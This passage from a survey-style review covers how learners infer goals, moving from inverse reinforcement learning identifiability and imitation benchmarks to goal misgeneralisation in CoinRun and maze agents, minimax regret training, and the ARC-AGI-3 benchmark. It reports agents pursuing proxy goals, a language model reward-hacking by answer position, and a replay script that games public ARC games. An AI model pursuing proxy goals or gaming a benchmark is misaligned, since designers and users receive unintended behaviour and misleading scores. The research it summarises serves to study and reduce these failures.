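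Shaping preserves the best policies in every environment, so this kind of ambiguity is harmless if the aim is good behaviour. The 1999 paper also proved that shaping and positive scaling are the only changes to the reward that are safe without further assumptions about the environment. Ambiguity is harmful when reward functions make the same actions optimal in the situations the demonstrator faced but different actions optimal elsewhere.

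### What other environments can settle

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent in a walled grid that always takes a shortest route to cell $x$. It passes through another cell, $y$, whenever a shortest route allows. Only $x$ may be rewarding, or $y$ may also carry a smaller reward. More demonstrations in the same maze cannot distinguish these explanations, but demonstrations with the walls moved can. In one new maze, the agent's route shows that $y$ is rewarding. In another, the agent heads for $y$ when $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ at most 4, which indicates how the two rewards compare.

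An experimenter who could choose the result of every action would need few environments to find out how much an agent values each state. The first environments offer the agent choices between pairs of states. Each one can test many pairs at once and halves the number of candidates for the best state, so 100 states need about seven environments. The same procedure finds the worst state. The experimenter then offers the agent a choice between each remaining state for certain and a gamble between the best and worst states. If the worst is worth 0 and the best 1, an agent that values a state at 0.3 accepts the gamble only when the chance of the best exceeds 0.3. The experimenter can narrow down the value of every state by adjusting these odds.

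Only the scale and zero point of the reward then remain unknown, and neither affects behaviour. Potential shaping adds no further ambiguity because Amin and Singh assume that the reward depends only on the state the agent arrives in, while a shaped reward usually depends on the previous state too.

They also tried a more realistic case, in which the experimenter could only place walls in a 10 × 10 grid. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The best method that used a single maze still misjudged some cell's reward by more than 5 on average.

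Demonstrators who sometimes take inferior actions can reveal more than perfect ones. If a person chooses one route 90% of the time and another 10%, the frequencies indicate how strong the preference is, whereas someone who always takes the better route reveals only which route is better. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) analyses a demonstrator of the first kind, whose probability of taking an action rises with the action's value.

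Even then, one environment isn't enough to determine the reward. With 100 states and four actions, there are 400 unknown rewards, but the policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the fourth probability in each state follows from the other three. The missing 100 reflect uncertainty about whether the demonstrator chose an action for its immediate reward or for the state it leads to. Cao and colleagues prove that observing policies for the same reward under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to a constant.

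Their reward depends on the state and action but not on the action's outcome. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) allows it to depend on the outcome too, which makes transfer much harder. Suppose a push moves a heavy block half the time. A reward of 2 for moving it and 0 for failing has the same average as a reward of 1 either way, so the demonstrator behaves identically under both. On a smoother floor, where the block moves 90% of the time, the averages are 1.8 and 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the probabilities of an action's outcomes change, the action can be given any average reward in the new environment by some reward function that fits the demonstrations. In the original environment, most such ambiguity does not affect the best policy.

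Collecting demonstrations in varied environments takes a lot of effort, so researchers have recently tried to choose the environments well. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that first collects demonstrations under each available set of dynamics, then selects the ones that should most reduce uncertainty about the reward. The method needed significantly fewer demonstrations to learn a reward that transferred.

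All these results also assume a model of how people act on their preferences. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains that most algorithms use one of three models, in which the demonstrator always acts optimally, chooses better actions more often, or balances reward against keeping their choices random. Real people are more complicated, and a wrong model can lead to a wrong reward even with unlimited data.

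### One scene, several possible goals

The theory mostly concerns an observer who knows the demonstrator's whole policy. Someone who shows a household robot how to do the laundry may provide only a few examples in one room. The main uncertainty is then which features of the scene matter. If the context counts as part of the state, as in the notation of Kirk and colleagues, a scene with a block of a new colour is a state the demonstrations never visited. Skalse and colleagues show that optimal demonstrations leave the reward in unvisited states almost unconstrained. How an imitator treats the new block therefore depends on assumptions built into its learning method.

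People make such assumptions easily. Toyer and colleagues cite an experiment in which 14-month-old infants imitated what they had seen someone do with an object, even after the object's colour or shape, or the look of the room, had changed. Researchers had tested learning algorithms mainly on altered versions of standard control tasks. In one, the demonstrations came from a four-legged robot, and the algorithm was tested on the same robot with two legs disabled. The algorithm had little to infer, because the goal was just to run forward.

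The goals in MAGICAL, a benchmark built by Toyer and colleagues, require more interpretation. A robot with a gripper moves among blocks, which come in four shapes and four colours, and coloured rectangles called goal regions.

| Task | Goal |
|---|---|
| MoveToCorner | Push the only block from the bottom right corner to the top left |
| MoveToRegion | Drive into the goal region and stay there |
| MatchRegions | Bring all the blocks of the region's colour into it, and no others |
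| MakeLine | Arrange all the blocks in a line |
| FindDupe | Find a copy of the block in the region and push it in too |
| FixColour | Remove the one block whose colour differs from its region's |
| ClusterColour | Sort the blocks into groups by colour |
| ClusterShape | Sort the blocks into groups by shape |

Each task has one demonstration scene, in which everything starts in a fixed position. With only one training context, there is no range of values to interpolate within. The test scenes come in seven variants:

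- Jitter shifts and turns the robot and objects slightly, by up to 5% of the possible range.
- Layout places them at random and also changes the size of the goal regions.
- Colour reassigns the colours.
- Shape reassigns the blocks' shapes.
- CountPlus changes the number of blocks, along with their shapes, colours and positions.
- Dynamics slightly changes friction and the strength of the robot's motors.
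- All combines every change that suits the task.

A scoring function gives 0 for doing nothing and 1 for perfect performance. In MatchRegions, the score is the share of matching blocks that are in the region times the share of blocks in the region that match. If the robot brings in two of three matching blocks and one that doesn't match, it scores $\frac{2}{3} \times \frac{2}{3} \approx 0.44$. Episodes last a fixed time, so an early ending cannot reveal the goal.

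MoveToCorner illustrates how the variants separate different interpretations of a demonstration. For each interpretation, the table shows how well a robot should do if it follows that interpretation perfectly.

| Reading | Jitter | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same movements | Likely to miss the block | Succeeds | Usually succeeds |
| Push a block of this colour to the top left | Succeeds | Fails if the colour changes | Succeeds |
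| Push a block of this shape to the top left | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails if the shape changes |
| Push any block to the top left | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Push any block to the opposite corner | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The Jitter variant separates repeating the demonstrated movements from all the other readings. Colour distinguishes a robot that pushes only blocks of the demonstrated colour from one that pushes any block, and Shape does the same for shape. No variant used in this task separates the last two readings, because the block always starts near the bottom right. The Layout variant would, but Toyer and colleagues left it out because a person watching the demonstration couldn't know which reading was correct. They also left out CountPlus, because the demonstration doesn't show what to do with a second block.

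MAGICAL's demonstration scenes are generally designed so that a person could infer the goal accurately enough to solve the test scenes. For instance, if colour is irrelevant, the demonstration scene should rule out the obvious mistake of thinking that it matters. The benchmark therefore tests whether algorithms can make inferences that people find easy.

### What the imitators learned

Toyer and colleagues tested two main methods. Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to train a network to predict the demonstrator's action from the current image. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains two networks against each other, a policy that acts in the environment and a discriminator that learns to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrator's. The policy receives reward for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's.

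Each method learned from ten demonstrations per task. The researchers trained with five random seeds and tested every policy 100 times on each variant. During training, they randomly shifted, rotated and recoloured the images slightly. In the multi-task versions, one network learned all eight tasks, with a separate output layer for each. The table shows average scores across tasks.

| Method | Demonstration scene | Jitter | Layout | Colour | Shape |
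|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Behavioural cloning, multi-task | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| GAIL | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| GAIL, multi-task | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

New layouts caused the largest drop for both single-task methods. Comparing averages slightly overstates this drop, because the Layout average leaves out MoveToCorner, one of the easiest tasks. On the seven tasks with both scores, behavioural cloning fell from 0.59 to 0.14 and GAIL from 0.69 to 0.22. In FixColour, agents drove in much the same forward arc wherever they and the blocks started, as expected from the first reading in the MoveToCorner table.

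On average, the agents coped better with new shapes than with new colours, which often made them freeze or drive the wrong way. They managed new shapes when they could ignore them, but not when a new arrangement of shapes required different movements. In MatchRegions, where shape is irrelevant, GAIL scored 0.94 in the demonstration scene and 0.93 with new shapes. In ClusterShape, where the robot has to sort by shape, GAIL's score fell from 0.44 to 0.01.

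Training on all the tasks together had mixed effects, although it gives an agent more evidence about which colours and shapes usually matter. It raised behavioural cloning's score on FixColour in the demonstration scene from 0.62 to 0.76. But with new colours, it lowered the method's score on MoveToCorner from 0.96 to 0.73 and on FindDupe from 0.60 to 0.31. Toyer and colleagues suggest that the network may have used colour to recognise which task it was in. Joint training reduced GAIL's score on MoveToCorner from 0.99 to 0.31 even in the demonstration scene. Conflicting gradients are another possible cause, but the researchers did not measure them.

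### Misread goals and missing skills

An imitator that scores low in a new scene may have misunderstood the goal, but it may also have failed to recognise the objects or to control the robot. On ClusterColour, behavioural cloning scored only 0.16 and GAIL 0.12 in the demonstration scene, where copying the demonstrator would have been enough, so low scores in other scenes on that task are weak evidence that the imitators misunderstood the goal.

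GAIL provides a cleaner comparison on MoveToRegion, MatchRegions, FindDupe and FixColour, which it nearly mastered. Its average score on them was 0.98 in the demonstration scene and 0.96 with altered friction and motors, but only about a third in new layouts. The agents had clearly learned the basic movements and could tolerate small physical changes, but either they had not learned the right goal or they could not find a route to it from a new position.

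An experiment with the camera suggests that perception strongly affects generalisation. By default, the image follows the robot, which always appears in the same place and facing the same way. Toyer and colleagues also trained agents with a fixed view of the whole workspace. In MoveToRegion, GAIL agents with the robot-centred view scored 0.71 in new layouts and 0.40 with new colours. With the fixed view, they scored 0.08 in new layouts and 0.95 with new colours. The demonstrator's behaviour was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how the agents processed what they saw.

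The robot-centred agents turned until the region was in the middle of the image and then drove forward, which works almost anywhere. When the region moved, agents with the fixed view often spun on the spot or got stuck in a corner. Driving to one particular place would have fitted the demonstrations equally well, but an agent that competently pursued that wrong goal, as in goal misgeneralisation, would have driven to the old location.

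These results don't fully separate the causes of the failures, because the view also affects which goal is easiest to learn. A more direct test would train the same network on demonstrations from many layouts. If it then succeeded in new layouts, the cause would be the single training scene rather than the network. Training it in the original scene with the scoring function as a reward would show how much of the failure remains when the goal is specified.

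### Minecraft tasks judged by people

MAGICAL's designers could write a formula for success. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) proposed a contest for goals that are hard to score this way. The contest has four tasks in the video game Minecraft, each with a short English description and no reward function. Entrants received human demonstrations and a baseline program that imitated them, but could use any method, including other kinds of human feedback. People who had read the same descriptions judged the results.

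According to the *Retrospective on the 2021 BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the three winning teams used very different approaches and performed about equally well overall, though they did well on different tasks. The contest attracted fewer entries than its sister competition, MineRL Diamond.

*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023) describes the 2022 contest, which turned the judgments into TrueSkill ratings. TrueSkill was designed to rank players of competitive games from the outcomes of their matches. It can show that one agent is better than another, but not how often either completes the task.

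*BEDD* (2023), a collection of demonstrations and evaluations from the BASALT contest, distinguishes BASALT from benchmarks in which human feedback is helpful but not necessary, because a BASALT agent cannot identify the task without some form of human guidance. That guidance includes a written description, so the contest doesn't isolate what an agent can infer from demonstrations alone.

### Robots in changed scenes

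Robot researchers have found the same sensitivity to layout in much larger systems. *VLS* (2026) describes sharp drops in performance when researchers add clutter, rearrange the objects or change the surface beneath them, and attributes the drops to policies learning correlations between actions and their training scenes. *Colosseum V2* (2026) extends an earlier benchmark, which covers visual and physical changes, to vision-language-action models. These networks take camera images and a written instruction and output movements.

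A written instruction is much less ambiguous than a demonstration, so models given written instructions help to show how much difficulty remains without that ambiguity. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-GAUGE*, tested 12 such models on pairs of tasks with goals and success criteria as similar as possible. The average score was 32.9% on tasks that resembled the training data and 7.2% on those that didn't. One model with a published success rate of 99.1% on LIBERO, a popular set of robot tasks, scored 8.0% overall. Another model's score on held-out scenarios rose by 72.4 points after extra training on scenarios chosen to address its weaknesses. Missing training data therefore caused at least some of its earlier failures, even though it had been told what to do.

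Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026) return to demonstrated goals in *The Imitator Game*. A robot watches a video of a person doing a task and has to achieve the same result in its own scene, with no separate description of the task. In one example, the person makes tea with a tea bag. The benchmark has four levels.

| Level | The robot's scene | What it should reproduce | Success on real robots |
|---|---|---|---|
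| L0 | Same objects, same layout | The movements | 0.42 |
| L1 | Same objects, rearranged | The final state of each object | 0.42 |
| L2 | Another object of the same kind, such as loose tea | The task | 0.39 |
| L3 | An object used differently, such as matcha powder | The purpose | 0.29 |

The success rates are averages over four models, each trained first on other tasks and then on ten demonstrations of each new task. Every level had the same amount of training data. Human evaluators judged success without knowing the level, so the L3 score also depends on whether they accepted matcha as fulfilling the demonstrator's purpose.

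Zhou and colleagues conclude that using an object in a different way is the main obstacle. Most of the decline from L2 to L3 comes from XSkill, the best of the four models, which fell from 0.56 to 0.29. The other three averaged 0.33 at L2 and 0.29 at L3, a difference that could be chance with 75 trials per model at each level. These three did poorly even when the scene matched the video.

One of those three, $\pi_{0.5}$, takes instructions in words, so the researchers gave it a detailed caption instead of the video. The caption stated the purpose of the task, and they checked it by hand. The model's success rate fell from 0.44 at L0 to 0.28 at L3. Stating the purpose did not prevent this drop, but the caption also described the person's layout and movements, which could mislead a robot with different objects.

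Another approach, meta-imitation learning, trains on demonstrations of many tasks so that the learner needs only a few demonstrations of a new one. Meta-reinforcement learning similarly uses earlier tasks to speed up trial and error. Toyer and colleagues note that work on meta-imitation learning had generally assumed similar settings for training and testing, so it did not address large differences between the demonstration scene and the robot's own.

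Zhou and colleagues tested a simpler version of this idea, in which a model trains on 15, 30 or 45 tasks and then on ten demonstrations of each new one. In simulation, this beat training on the ten demonstrations alone for 12 of 15 model variants, and it raised XSkill's success rate from 0.35 to 0.73. Training on more tasks helped almost every variant. With only a single video of the new task and no further training, no variant exceeded 0.13 in simulation, though XSkill reached 0.29 on real robots, where people rather than a program judged success.

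## Specified rewards that still leave the learned goal open

An imitator has to guess which features of a demonstration matter. An agent trained with a reward function can face a similar ambiguity, even though the designer has written the goal down and the agent gets feedback on every attempt, because that feedback comes only from its training levels. If two goals earn the same reward in all of those levels, training cannot favour one over the other.

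In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. Suppose the agent always touches the coin at the same moment as it reaches the end. If a researcher rewarded reaching the end instead of touching the coin, and repeated the training with the same random numbers, every reward and update would be the same, and training would produce an identical network. The two agents would therefore do the same thing in a level with the coin in the middle, even though the designer wants different things in the two cases. Their behaviour there would depend on the network and the learning algorithm.

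### Moved coins and moved cheese

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 CoinRun levels with the coin at the end of each level, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable position. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers also trained agents in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agents still went to that corner.

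Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent trained on a correct reward competently pursues a proxy goal in a new situation. Here the proxy goal is to go right, or to go to the corner, which matches the intended goal in training but not elsewhere. If the agent dies or gets stuck, that is a capability failure instead. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) also requires that the agent be able to achieve the intended goal in the new situation, or learn to do so quickly.

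An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident, so its test return is well above zero. Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment and tested their agent with an invisible coin. The agent earned almost the same reward as when the coin was visible, which suggests that it was not steering towards the coin at all. In a similar comparison, Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed fewer coins than an agent blind to the coin would, so the coin may have influenced them somewhat.

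In another maze, the target during training was a yellow diagonal line. When the agents then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, they chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the designer intended, because the training reward was consistent with seeking either yellow things or lines.

The proxy goal does not have to match the reward perfectly. In one game, agents earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which only delayed their reward.

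*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes the same fault in a language model. The correct answer to every multiple-choice question in training was option A, and the model learned to choose by position.

### Why new seeds miss the fault

The usual test for overfitting would not have exposed this. New seeds give CoinRun new layouts and enemies, but the generator still puts the coin at the far right, so an agent that runs right does as well as one that looks for the coin. In the original CoinRun experiments, the larger network succeeded on about 98% of new levels. This shows that it could cope with unfamiliar obstacles, but not which of the two goals it had learned.

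More test levels or training runs would make the score more precise but would not show which goal the agent learned. Langosco and colleagues point out that Procgen draws its training and test levels from the same distribution, so they had to modify the games.

Even in a benchmark with named factors, someone has to think of varying the coin's position. Shah and colleagues point out that an agent might come to rely on any feature that stays fixed throughout training, and they regard anticipating all the relevant features as a core difficulty.

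### What the agents had learned

"Go right" describes behaviour that other goals could also produce. PPO trains a policy together with a value function. Langosco and colleagues found that the value estimate was much higher at the end of a CoinRun level than elsewhere, and that the presence of a coin made no clear difference. The value function seemed to have learned the end wall as the goal. But when agents could pass through the wall, they kept running right in all 114 cases, even though the value estimate peaked just before it. The policy and the value function had learned different proxies from the same rewards.

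The maze agents pursued a single goal less consistently. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of Langosco and colleagues' networks, which had trained with the cheese anywhere in a 5 × 5 area in the corner. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner forked, and it reached the cheese in about 71%. They could predict its choice 82% of the time from three distances, such as the distance from the fork to the cheese. It was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was close by.

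Mini and colleagues also found 11 channels in the middle of the network that tracked the position of the cheese. By changing a single number in one of them, they could often send the agent to a place they chose, even when the real cheese was elsewhere in the maze. The network clearly responded to cheese. It pursued both goals, and the layout of the maze helped determine which one the agent headed for.

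Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* that an ordinary CoinRun agent's internal representation does not include the coin. They trained two helper programs on levels with moved coins to decide when an expert should take over from the agent. The helper given the screen image called the expert at 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The helper given only the agent's internal representation called the expert less often with the coin present (6.1%) than without it (13.4%), and mostly near ledges.

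They looked only at the network's second-to-last layer, so an earlier one may have represented the coin. But the difference makes sense, because an agent whose cheese moves around within a corner area has to locate it to finish the maze, whereas CoinRun's coin is always in the same place, so nothing in training requires the network to track it.

Predicting which proxy an agent will learn is harder. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape in small mazes, then offered them 276 pairs of objects. They gave each object a single score for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 90% of unseen pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what happened with the yellow gem. Agents that later trained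 on a second target kept some of their preference for features of the first, so two agents with the same current reward can differ because of what they learned earlier.

### Training levels that separate the goals

The obvious remedy is to move the coin during training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing it at random in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and larger shares reduced it further. Shah and colleagues instead spread the coins over the last 20% of the level. Their agent then went for coins anywhere in the level, even where it had never encountered one.

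Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the corner area where the cheese could appear in mazes, and agents kept relying on location until the area was quite large. The small amount of variation that was enough in CoinRun may therefore not be enough in other games.

Even a reward that distinguishes the goals may do so too weakly. In one of Shah and colleagues' gridworlds, an agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it. Shields give no reward but protect it from monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always around, kept collecting shields in longer episodes after the monsters had gone. Although only apples gave reward, preferring shields had reduced the agents' total reward little during training. Training on 100-step episodes solved the problem.

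The cost of a proxy goal is easy to calculate. Suppose that reaching the coin pays 10 points, and that 1% of training levels have a moved coin. A policy that succeeds on all the ordinary levels and fails on exactly those with a moved coin has an average return of

$$0.99 \times 10 + 0.01 \times 0 = 9.9$$

An agent that misses every moved coin loses only 0.1 points compared with a perfect policy, and one that hits about 55% of them by accident loses only 0.045. The fault would be almost as hard to detect in a held-out test with the same mixture of levels as in the original test. For an agent that completes 98% of levels, a test of 384 episodes has a standard error of about 0.07 points, so a loss of this size could easily be chance.

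Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, formalise this arithmetic as a theorem. They call a level proxy-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short on the true goal by more than a chosen amount. Returns range from 0 to 1, and training can stop at any policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If the share of distinguishing levels is at most $\varepsilon$, at least one of these policies is optimal for the proxy goal in every level. Whether training finds such a policy depends on the network and the algorithm.

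Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three small gridworlds and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. The table shows roughly what share an agent needed to learn the true goal when it trained on randomly drawn levels.

| Game | True goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
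| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

Below these shares, agents still did well on ordinary levels and competently pursued the proxy goal on the distinguishing levels. Longer training helped only a little. In the dish game, agents trained with 0.1% distinguishing levels gradually learned the true goal when training continued past the standard 200 million steps, but agents trained with smaller shares had not learned it even after 1.5 billion steps.

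The dish result also depends on the agent's observations. These included the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once, to encourage the agent to learn the proxy goal. When each position appeared once, ordinary training was fairly robust even with very few distinguishing levels.

### Minimax regret

Rare levels count for little in an average, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a different objective. It is based on regret, the quantity that the optimality gap averages: the best possible return in a level minus the policy's own. Write $\text{Regret}(\pi, c)$ for the regret of policy $\pi$ in the level that context $c$ produces. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose largest regret in any level is as small as possible:

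$$\min_\pi \max_c \ \text{Regret}(\pi, c)$$

Suppose one CoinRun agent has learned to run right very well, while another looks for the coin but is slightly less skilled. If the coin is moved in 1% of levels, a different agent scores higher on each of the two objectives.

| Policy | Return, coin at the end | Return, coin moved | Average return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run right | 10 | 0 | 9.9 | 10 |
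| Look for the coin | 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 0.2 |

In practice, a second program, the adversary, chooses the training levels. It draws levels from the generator, estimates the agent's regret in each and keeps those with the highest estimates. The agent trains on these, and the adversary updates its estimates. If the agent runs past coins that have been moved, levels with moved coins soon make up much more than 1% of its training. At 50%, running right would earn an average of 5 points, compared with 9.9 at 1%. Once the agent learns to find the coin, its regret in those levels falls and other levels replace them.

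Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on any mixture of levels from the same set. The adversary could have chosen the test mixture, so the policy's regret there cannot exceed its worst-case regret. The simplest version of the proof assumes that the agent can see everything about the level. One policy can then be optimal on every level, as Irpan and Song's condition requires, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero.

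Choosing the levels with the lowest return does not work, because it favours levels that cannot be solved. In a maze with walls around the cheese, every policy scores zero, so the return is the lowest possible even though there is no regret. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this method in the corner game, usually about 80% of the levels the adversary had stored were impossible to solve, and the agents failed to learn even the ordinary ones.

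When the adversary chose levels by regret, it usually picked distinguishing ones. In the corner game, every version of the method led to the true goal when only 1% of levels were distinguishing, whereas random training needed 10%. The best version, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of stored levels. It was highly robust in all three games when it had exact values for the best possible return, even if only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. Training took up to about twice as long because the agent also had to play levels just to estimate its regret.

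Those exact values came from a program that solved each small maze. This is impractical in complex environments because exact regret requires the optimal policy, as *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested an estimate that replaces the best possible return with the highest return the agent has ever achieved in that level. In the keys game, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary random training. An agent that collects keys rarely achieves a high return in levels with few chests, so its estimated regret there is low even though it is pursuing the wrong goal.

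Researchers are still working on better estimates, as in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026). *Dreaming in Code* instead selects levels that the agent solves only some of the time. This avoids estimating the best return, but it could overlook a level in which the agent always runs past the coin, because repeated failure doesn't show whether the level can be solved.

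The adversary also needs distinguishing levels to choose from. In the main experiments, ACCEL's alterations could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, and no version was reliable if the original generator produced no distinguishing levels. When the researchers allowed alterations that moved the cheese, ACCEL succeeded even if the original generator never varied the cheese's position. But the researchers had supplied the missing variation themselves by choosing to alter that position.

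### When no training level separates the goals

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to recover the intended goal in *CoinRun* without using any reward from levels where the coin had been moved. They first trained an agent in the usual way, then let it explore 50 of these levels for 50 steps each. An algorithm called ACE compared the new images with rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produced two possible reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and the other for getting the coin.

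A person could then look at one typical high-scoring image for each of the two reward functions and pick the right function. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on levels where the coin had been moved, using the chosen function as its reward. A "prudent" version skipped the human choice and maximised the average of the two functions. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 levels, along with a simple program that always moves right and jumps at random.

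| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| ACE, average of both functions | 65.4% |
| ACE, person chooses the function | 71.7% |

The first row is needed to interpret the others, because an agent can get 55.5% of the coins without looking for them. A success rate of 59% is therefore weak evidence that an agent partly understands the goal. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the agent with standard training gained the other 3.6 points just by avoiding monsters, lava and places where it could get stuck. Their ACE agent beat the simple program by 16.2 points and sometimes turned back for a coin it had passed.

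That is a clear improvement, though the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. Unlike the standard agent, it had extra practice on moved-coin levels, so some of the gain could come from better play. The algorithm is proprietary, which makes the result hard for others to check. The person's choice between two images also supplied the one bit of information that the training reward lacked.

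An agent could also ask for help when it is unsure. Trinh and colleagues let a standard CoinRun agent hand control to an expert when it was uncertain which action to take. This improved results, but the agent asked mostly after reaching the right-hand wall, when it had already missed the coin. Asking at random moments worked better. An agent that does not register the coin has no reason to be unsure when the coin is in an unusual place.

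### Rewards compared with demonstrations

Langosco and colleagues compare their results to the ambiguity that Amin and Singh studied in demonstrations, where several rewards explain the same behaviour until the situation changes. The amount of feedback makes little difference to this ambiguity. MAGICAL's imitators had ten demonstrations in one scene, while the CoinRun agents had 200 million steps of correct feedback in 100,000 levels. Neither set of training situations included the variation needed to distinguish the intended goal from the alternatives.

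A reward function does make that variation much easier to add. A program can score an agent's attempts in any level the generator produces, so moving the coin in 2,000 of 100,000 levels takes almost no extra work. With demonstrations, somebody has to play the new levels. Minimax regret training depends on this automatic scoring, because the adversary searches through huge numbers of levels and needs a score for each.

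Feedback during the test can help too, but only if the agent has learned to use it. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and trained alongside an expert that often showed it that order. They then paired it with a partner that always took a wrong order. The agent could observe that its rewards were negative, but it kept following the partner and did far worse than an agent acting at random. Following had always earned reward in training, so the agent had never needed to treat negative reward as a reason to stop.

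A reward function also loses its advantage if it is wrong in the new levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable there, but acknowledge that it may not be in practice. A designer who has only seen coins at the end of a level might write a reward for reaching the end. Moving the coin would then not teach the agent to pursue it, however much regret training the agent received, whereas a person demonstrating the same level would go and get the coin.

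## Games that state neither rules nor goal

CoinRun's agents learned from a reward and MAGICAL's from demonstrations. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, gives an agent neither before it plays. The agent has to act to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The prompt for language models includes the sentence "Your goal is to win" but doesn't explain how.

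Each level has a win condition, and the next level begins when the agent meets it. The games give no points along the way, so this change of level is the only sign of success. They also have no unscored adaptation episodes, so exploratory moves count towards the score.

ARC-AGI-3 also differs from the reinforcement learning benchmarks in the agents it tests. A Procgen agent learns about a game only from a fixed set of training levels, whereas ARC-AGI-3 mostly tests general language models already trained on huge amounts of text and code. The benchmark has no standard training set, so nobody can calculate a generalisation gap, and how unfamiliar a game is to a model depends on the developer's choice of training data.

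### From the first frame to the later levels

At each turn, the agent receives a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours, or a short series of grids if something moves. It replies with one action. Depending on the game, it can press one of up to five keys, undo its last move or select a cell by its coordinates. Nothing changes between turns, so reaction speed doesn't matter.

The game tu93 is a maze, but an agent new to it sees only an arrangement of colours in the first frame. A sensible start is to press a key and compare the new frame with the old one. If a small block has shifted, it is probably the player, and whatever stops it is probably a wall. When the next level appears, the agent knows that its last few moves achieved the goal, though not yet which part of them mattered. Later levels add guards and combat rules, then moving patrols, whose positions the agent has to predict.

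ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how one language model handled this game when it could write and run code. GPT-6 Astra first wrote a program for solving mazes, then one for the combat rules and another for the patrols. A fourth program checked the model's predictions against what happened in the game.

More than one rule may fit an early level. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) describes FT09, a game in which small patterned tiles show which neighbouring tiles must match a reference colour and which must differ from it. If all the neighbours in one level had to match, an agent could finish it by giving every tile the reference colour, but that rule would fail in any level where a neighbour had to differ. CoinRun had the same ambiguity, but its agents had stopped learning by the time they met a moved coin, whereas an agent in ARC-AGI-3 can still correct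 its rule.

The technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the designers build games that state neither rules nor goal. Each game has at least six levels and several mechanics, and later levels combine what earlier ones introduced. The first level is a tutorial that random play can sometimes pass. In the game ls20, random play passes it once in 355 attempts, whereas the general limit is once in 10,000.

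The designers also try to keep outside knowledge from helping. They use no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go", and rely on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. To test for novelty, they consider two games probably too similar if a single program could solve both and still be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined.

### Public and hidden games

The benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 fully private ones. The public games demonstrate the format. They are easier than the other games and lack many of their mechanics. ARC Prize uses the semi-private set to test commercial models through their developers' servers, which carries a small risk of leaks, and keeps the fully private set for its annual competition.

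The official leaderboard excludes scores on the public games. To show why, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on these games by replaying human moves, similar to the scripts that did well on Atari and Sonic.

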